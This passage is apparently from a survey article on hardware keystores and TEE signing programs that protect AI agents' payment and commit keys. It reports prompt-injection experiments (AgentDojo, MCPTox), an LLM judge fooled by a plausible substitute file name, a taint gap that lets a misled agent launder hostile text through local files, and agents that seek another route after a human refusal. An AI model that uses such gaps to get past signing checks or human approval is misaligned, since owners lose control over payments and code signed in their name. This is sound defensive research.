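Giving each protocol a separate program and key, as On-board Credentials did, would be safer. The protocols would share only the interpreter and its cryptographic functions, so a bug in the A2A program would expose only the card key unless the attacker could also break out of the interpreter. Interpretation slows the programs somewhat, but Ekberg and colleagues found the overall performance comparable to that of slower security chips, such as smart cards. That should be fast enough for short payment messages.

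Correcting a program changes its hash, so the company has to approve the new version before it can use the old key. But under the On-board Credentials derivation, the old version still has access to the local key, and a hostile host could keep that version and run it again. After fixing a serious bug, the company should therefore create a new signing key that only the new version can open, and tell payment providers to reject the old key.

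Aura would make the trusted code much larger. Its Agent Kernel filters text for personal data, tracks which information came from untrusted sources, and uses a language model to check whether an action matches the user's request. These checks may catch attacks that simple rules miss. But a language model is large and unpredictable, and it may process some of the same hostile text that misled the agent, so it shouldn't be able to authorise a signature by itself.

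InterSAGE's rule for combining permissions suggests a better way to divide the checks between the TEE and the host. The TEE would apply a few strict rules, such as the maximum price, and the host could run larger checks that can only add restrictions. A misled language model on the host might fail to block a bad purchase, but it couldn't raise the maximum price.

### A purchase through an extended keystore

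The phone in the earlier example could combine these ideas. The whole design is hypothetical, although several parts of it exist:

| Step | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| 1. The phone installs a small AP2 signing program in its TEE | TEEP has approval as a standard, but phone makers seldom let outside developers install such programs |
| 2. The program creates a payment key that only its own code can use | On-board Credentials had the necessary sealing; this program is proposed |
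| 3. The owner signs limits for the purchase with a separate key that requires a fingerprint | AP2 specifies the limits, and Android supports such keys |
| 4. The shopping agent, installed as its own app, submits the shop, item and price as separate fields | Android identifies the app; the interface for these fields is proposed |
| 5. The signing program checks the fields against the limits, updates a protected total, adds an AP2 label and signs | Proposed |
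| 6. The payment provider verifies the signature and the limits | AP2 specifies this |

If a poisoned tool makes the coding agent request a payment, Android reports the coding agent's user ID to the signing program, which rejects the request. The tool can't disguise the request as a login either, because the program accepts only the fields of an order and builds the signed message itself.

An attacker who controls Android's kernel could impersonate the shopping agent, but the signing program would accept only orders for running shoes costing up to 120 euros, and only until the protected total ran out. This check adds limited protection for this key because AP2 already requires the payment side to confirm that a purchase fits the owner's limits. The provider should therefore reject an order for 11,900 euros even if an ordinary keystore signs it. The provider's check also runs on a machine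 that the attacker doesn't control.

The check inside the TEE is more useful for the card key. Other agents can verify the signature on the shopping agent's card, but they can't tell whether the network address on the card is the one the owner intended. With an ordinary keystore, an attacker who controlled the kernel could sign a card that directs work to their own server. A signing program in the TEE could reject any address that the owner hadn't approved through a trusted display. The check is moderately useful for the commit key, since a program could restrict the key to certain projects but couldn't determine whether the code was safe.

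If the shopping agent chooses the worse pair of shoes for 119 euros, every check passes and the program signs.

### How the designs compare

| Design | What identifies the caller | What the agent receives | What separates protocols | Where the policy check runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-board Credentials | The hash of the credential program | The program's result | A separate program and key for each, if developers choose | Inside the TEE in the full version |
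| SHADI | Process, file path and optional file hash | A secret, a result, or nothing if a child tool receives the secret | Separate secrets and rules, but no protocol label | On the host |
| Aura | Process ID, user ID and security label from the operating system | A handle and signatures | One key per agent, with no specified protocol label | In the measured Agent Kernel, using caller data from the host |
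| InterSAGE | The agent's identity card and its kernel | A handle and signatures | One key for several purposes, with no label in the formulas | In the agent's kernel, which may or may not be in a TEE |
| Hypothetical AP2 program | App ID from Android | A signature on a checked order | A separate program, key and label | Inside the TEE, using the app ID from the host |

None of these systems meets every condition for safe sharing. On-board Credentials comes closest on separating keys, but it left each program's author to handle labels, quotas and retired versions. SHADI doesn't build and label the messages that agents sign. Aura and InterSAGE reuse one key for different purposes without specifying how to keep the signatures apart. The hypothetical program would still need a quota for each agent, and it couldn't distinguish between two agents that shared one app.

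Some of these gaps would be easy to close. Labels need only a few bytes per message and an agreed format, and a quota needs only a small counter. Reliably identifying the caller is much harder on a phone, because it requires either moving the agents into a TEE or trusting the operating system that the TEE was supposed to exclude.

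## Does a hardware keystore stop a misled agent from misusing a key?

A hardware keystore alone can't stop a misled agent from misusing a key, because the agent can get a harmful signature without a copy of the key. In the project poster *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing*, Sambrook identifies the main risk as the gap between what the user intended and what the agent eventually tries to do. To close that gap, Sambrook and Sovio built a signing system and then attacked it. The keystore is only the last of the system's five layers.

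### Two Git commits and five layers

Suppose a developer has already reviewed an exact patch and asks the coding agent only to apply and commit it. The request passes through the layers in order:

1. Registration. When setting up the system, the operator registers the agent and the keystore and lists the tools the agent may call. An unregistered program can't open a session.
2. Session. For each turn of the conversation, the agent gets a short-lived encrypted token containing its identity, its permitted tools, a signing limit and the developer's exact request. The system locks the request before the agent reads any outside text, so hidden instructions can't change it later.
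3. Fixed checks. Before the agent starts, the developer's software registers a SHA-256 hash of the approved content. When the agent asks for a signature, the system hashes what the agent submitted and rejects it if the two hashes differ. It also checks the tool list and the signing limit.
4. Judge. A small language model compares the developer's request with a description of the signing call, which includes the file's name and size but not its contents. It can approve the call, block it or refer it to a person.
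5. Hardware signing. The token signs through PKCS#11 and returns only the signature.

If a poisoned README leads the agent to change one line of the patch, the hashes no longer match and the request fails at the third layer in under a millisecond. The agent can't register a new hash because the tool for that isn't on its list.

Now suppose the developer asks the agent to find the bug, write a fix and commit it. Nobody can register the fix's hash in advance because it doesn't exist yet. The third layer can still check the tool and the signing limit, but not the content. If the judge doesn't block the request, the system asks a person to approve it and treats silence as a refusal.

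The system also asks a person when the agent has fetched a web page during the session, even if the developer registered a hash. It marks such sessions as "tainted", and the agent can't remove the mark.

The prototype can't yet produce signatures that Git accepts. It signs the project's files and the commit message, but a real Git signature also covers details such as the time of the commit, which nobody knows in advance. Sambrook and Sovio consider fixing this ordinary engineering work. The system would have to check the files and message against the approved version, then build the rest of the commit itself.

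### How often did the attacks succeed?

The main test used attack text from AgentDojo, a public benchmark for prompt injection. Sambrook and Sovio combined three document-signing tasks with four attacker goals to make 12 scenarios. They ran each scenario four times on each of three models, both with and without the full system, for 144 trials in each condition.

| Attacker's goal | Trials | Successes without the full system | Successes with it | Where the key was in the baseline |
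|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign a different document (two versions) | 72 | 16 (22.2%) | 0 | Keystore |
| Sign an extra document before the main task | 36 | 2 (5.6%) | 0 | Keystore |
| Read out the private key | 36 | 8 (22.2%) | 0 | Ordinary file |
| All | 144 | 26 (18.1%) | 0 | |

The confidence interval for the zero reaches up to 2.6%.

In the signing attacks, the baseline kept the key in the same keystore and turned off only the other checks. The attacker still got a signature in 18 of 108 trials, so protecting the key from theft did not prevent its misuse. The key-reading attack, by contrast, could not have worked against the full system, because there is no key file to read.

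Qwen2.5-72B signed the wrong document in 11 of 24 trials but never revealed the key. DeepSeek-V4-Flash signed the wrong document only once but revealed the key in 6 of 12 trials. A model that resists one attack therefore may not resist another.

These baseline figures don't estimate how often attacks succeed in ordinary use. The researchers told all the models to follow every instruction they read, and excluded a fourth model, Minimax-M27, from the main result because only 1 of 48 attacks on it succeeded.

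The system did not block any legitimate work. The models completed all 20 harmless tasks they attempted, but half were baseline runs, so only 10 tested the protections. When a run needed a person's approval, the test software gave it automatically.

### Attacks through tool descriptions

MCPTox, a public collection of attacks hidden in MCP tool descriptions, succeeded against the three models in 37% to 48% of trials. When Sambrook and Sovio adapted the attacks to signing tools, the success rate fell to between 3% and 9%, so they wrote three stronger descriptions that each redirected a signature to a file the attacker chose.

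When the operator had registered the right document's hash, the new attacks succeeded in 17 of 27 trials without the checks and in none with the checks. The hash comparison works equally well against both kinds of attack because it checks what the agent submits, regardless of what misled it.

The researchers then tested open-ended requests, with no registered hash, on the two models that had been vulnerable to these attacks. Without the checks, 56 of 60 attacks succeeded. With the checks, none succeeded, even though the judge approved every signing call. The attacks failed only because the system asked for human approval and nobody answered. The test shows that the system waits for approval, but it did not measure whether a person would refuse.

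### The judge and the plausible file name

To find out what the judge contributes, Sambrook and Sovio turned off the hash check and the human approval. The user asked for a signature on `contract.txt`, and the attacker tried to substitute another file.

| Name of the substitute file | Attack success without the judge | Attack success with the judge alone |
|---|---|---|
| `appendix_b.txt` | 54 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
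| `contract_v2_final_approved.txt` | 45 of 60 | 44 of 60 |

The judge stopped the substitution when the file's name was unrelated to the contract, but it did not stop it in any of the 60 trials where the name looked like a later version of the contract. The agent chooses the file name, so an attacker who misleads the agent can influence part of what the judge sees.

The judge also failed when the user's request didn't name a document, because it had nothing to compare the file with. It stopped every attempt to sign `budget_leak.txt` in an earlier test, but it had instructions to block file names containing words such as "leak".

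Sambrook and Sovio therefore don't rely on the judge for security. If the operator has registered a hash, the comparison determines whether the content is right. Otherwise, a person has to approve the request. The judge only blocks obvious attacks so that nobody has to review them. Removing it would save about a second per signature, but the operator would have to answer more requests.

Giving the judge the file's contents might help it recognise a substitute, but those contents could include instructions aimed at the judge.

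### Delays when several agents sign

On the software token used for most of the tests, signing took about 10 milliseconds without the judge and 1.07 seconds with it. On a physical TPM, the figures were 0.35 and 1.41 seconds. These delays hardly matter for a single commit.

Delays matter more when agents share a keystore. With 20 agents signing at once on the software token, the average wait was 0.17 seconds without the judge and 23.6 seconds with it, because one copy of the judge handled the requests one at a time. On the TPM, the average wait was 31 seconds even without the judge, and 67 of 100 requests failed. Most failed because the agents' five-minute sessions expired or the agents reached their signing limits. Sambrook and Sovio recommend the system only for infrequent, valuable signatures.

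### What the attack tests leave open

The 144 trials repeat 12 scenarios, so they provide less information than the 144 independent trials that the confidence interval assumes. The result with a registered hash also follows from the design, since a different document has a different hash. The test is therefore better evidence that the researchers' code works than that real attacks would succeed less than 2.6% of the time.

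Using a software token matters less because the checks that prevented misuse run outside the token, and the system also passed its functional tests on the TPM. But the researchers didn't repeat the attacks there, and tests with a software token provide no evidence about resistance to physical theft.

The attacks mainly targeted text documents, although the paper uses Git commits as its running example. The prototype doesn't let the agent write files, which a coding agent needs to do. Adding file writing would create a gap, because the taint mark covers web pages but not local files. A misled agent could save text from a hostile page, start a new session, read the file back and ask for a signature without the mark. To prevent this, the system would need to mark the file too.

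The tests also exclude a compromised operating-system kernel, which could bypass the checks because they run on the host. An agent with a shell might also bypass them if ordinary Git or SSH software on that machine can use the key. Sambrook and Sovio therefore advise operators to give the agent a separate key and keep that software's configuration off the agent's machine.

### Do other credential brokers prevent misuse?

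A credential broker is a program that keeps a secret and uses it on the agent's behalf. Tests of other brokers provide good evidence that they hide secrets from agents, but much less evidence about whether they prevent misuse.

*CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) tested a broker that adds a web service's key to a request only after checking the destination and the request's structure. In tests that prompted the agent to reveal the key, the key leaked every time when the agent held it and never when the broker did. Attempts to use a credential for a forbidden purpose never succeeded, with or without the broker, so that test doesn't show that the broker prevents misuse.

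Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) report in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* that the credential stayed hidden in all 16 checks that Corvic, which sells such a broker, ran on its own product. They call this protection "necessary rather than sufficient", because an agent that holds no secret can still request a destructive action that its permissions allow. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a similar design for healthcare. An attacker who takes over an agent can still send requests through the broker, but the broker restricts their destination, size and frequency.

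### Do people notice a harmful request?

If the content to be signed isn't fixed in advance, the system's security depends on the person who approves the signature. In other studies, people often approved requests they should have refused.

In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 agent requests each, half of them harmful. In one example, a user wants an auditor to receive only invoice totals, but hidden text leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into `report.csv`. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor, and both the recipient and the file name look right.

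| What the approval screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original limits and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

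More information probably helped, but even with the best screen, almost a quarter of the harmful requests got through. The difference between the last two screens could be due to chance. The study was small, and participants may have been unusually alert because half the requests were harmful.

A signing request that shows only `contract_v2_final_approved.txt` gives a person little more information than it gave the judge. The screen should at least show how the file differs from the one the user named.

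Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied people without software backgrounds who supervised an AI assistant through a short simulation of a day. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 people who had to approve every action allowed 40.3% of these extra actions. Some may have welcomed the help, since 30 of them let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight. But they also allowed about 32% of the other extra actions, including reading private messages and buying travel insurance.

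An attacker may also get several chances. If a person wrongly approves each harmful request with probability a, and the decisions are independent, the chance of at least one approval in n requests is

1 − (1 − a)ⁿ

At the 24.2% rate from Hossain and colleagues' best screen, five requests would give the attacker a 75% chance of succeeding at least once if each decision were independent. Real decisions aren't, since a person who refuses one strange request may become suspicious of the next. But Sambrook and Sovio hadn't yet limited how many requests the system can send to a person, and an agent may keep trying. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that agents are designed to look for another way to proceed after a refusal.

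### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the tendency to check requests less carefully after seeing many of them. The practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* described clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping the review when they were short of time.

The largest study of real behaviour here, *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026), followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of changes written by coding agents. Reviewers approved 27.9% of changes in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth, while their comments on the code fell by 22%. Over the same months, approval of changes written by people fell in the same projects.

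The agents may have written better code, which would make it reasonable for reviewers to approve more of it. Yu and colleagues did not measure code quality directly, but they consider habit a more likely explanation because reviewers who became more approving also tended to comment less.

Some users stop reviewing actions at all. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, including some of those 80, the approval request didn't show what the action would do. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code that file contains.

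The simplest remedy is to ask for approval less often. Anthropic found that automatically approving actions inside a sandbox reduced its Claude Code agent's approval requests by 84%, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). Automatic approval doesn't work as well for signatures, because a signed payment or commit takes effect outside the sandbox. A keystore could still reduce requests by requiring approval only for valuable signatures, such as those on code releases but not test commits.

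*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests rotating reviewers between tasks, flagging careless approvals and barring people from approving work that benefits them. A company could do this, but a phone's owner usually has nobody to share the reviewing with.

An approval must also apply only to the action the person saw. Ganesan (2026), in *Agent Authenticator*, proposes sending a summary of each risky action to the owner's phone, where the owner signs a hash covering exactly that action. A compromised agent couldn't use the approval for something else. Ganesan hasn't fully implemented the design, and it would not stop an owner from approving a harmful action out of habit.

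### What does prior commitment cost?

Commitment avoids many of these problems because the owner decides before the agent reads anything that could mislead it. Sambrook and Sovio suggest extending the idea beyond documents, for example by fixing a payment's amount and recipient before an agent reads an invoice. *SUDP* (2026) proposes a similar rule for secrets in general, in which a custodian uses a secret only for one specific operation the user has authorised.

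The cost is that the agent has less to decide:

| What the owner fixes in advance | What the agent can still choose | What a misled agent could do |
|---|---|---|
| The exact patch or order | Nothing about the content | Fail to finish the job |
| Limits, such as running shoes for up to 120 euros | The shop, the pair and the price | Buy a bad pair within the limits |
| Nothing, but the owner approves each result | Everything until the owner checks it | Anything the owner fails to notice |

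With an exact patch, the agent adds little, since a short script could apply and commit it. The developer also still has to review the patch, but earlier. If an agent wrote the patch after reading a poisoned file and the developer approved it too quickly, the hash protects the bad patch as well as it would a good one.

Limits are a useful compromise, but people may be reluctant to set them. Another group in Yan's study could set standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They chose "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules, which left most decisions for later. This group blocked fewer of the extra actions than the people who reviewed each action individually, and participants approved 133 of the 148 that went through. The comparison wasn't fully randomised, because Yan assigned all the later recruits to this group.

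Software can apply some limits without the owner having to write rules. *Controlled Autonomy for Agentic AI* (Ali, Mavroeidis and colleagues, 2026) tested a program that allowed an agent to send data or money only to recipients named in the user's request or listed in the organisation's directory. The program also allowed risky actions such as deletion only if the request contained a matching word. On AgentDojo, it blocked 88.9% of the attacks that would have changed something and left 91 of 97 user tasks unaffected. The test replayed known sequences of actions instead of running a live model, so it doesn't show whether an agent would have found another way to do the harm.

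A payment's outcome can change between the check and the purchase. *Proof-Gated Signing* (Ghosh, 2026) addresses this for agents that trade cryptocurrency. Its system simulates each transaction, checks the result against the owner's limits and adds conditions to what it signs. If the price moves too far before the transaction runs, the owner's wallet cancels it. A hash can't protect against this, because the signed bytes stay the same even when their effect changes.

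In tests that Ghosh designed, the system prevented 131 of 140 harmful transactions or series of transactions and allowed 117 of 120 legitimate ones. All nine failures were slow thefts, in which the agent made 20 to 30 trades that each lost a small, permitted amount. A separate $5,000 limit on total losses per session kept the largest of these thefts to $4,760.
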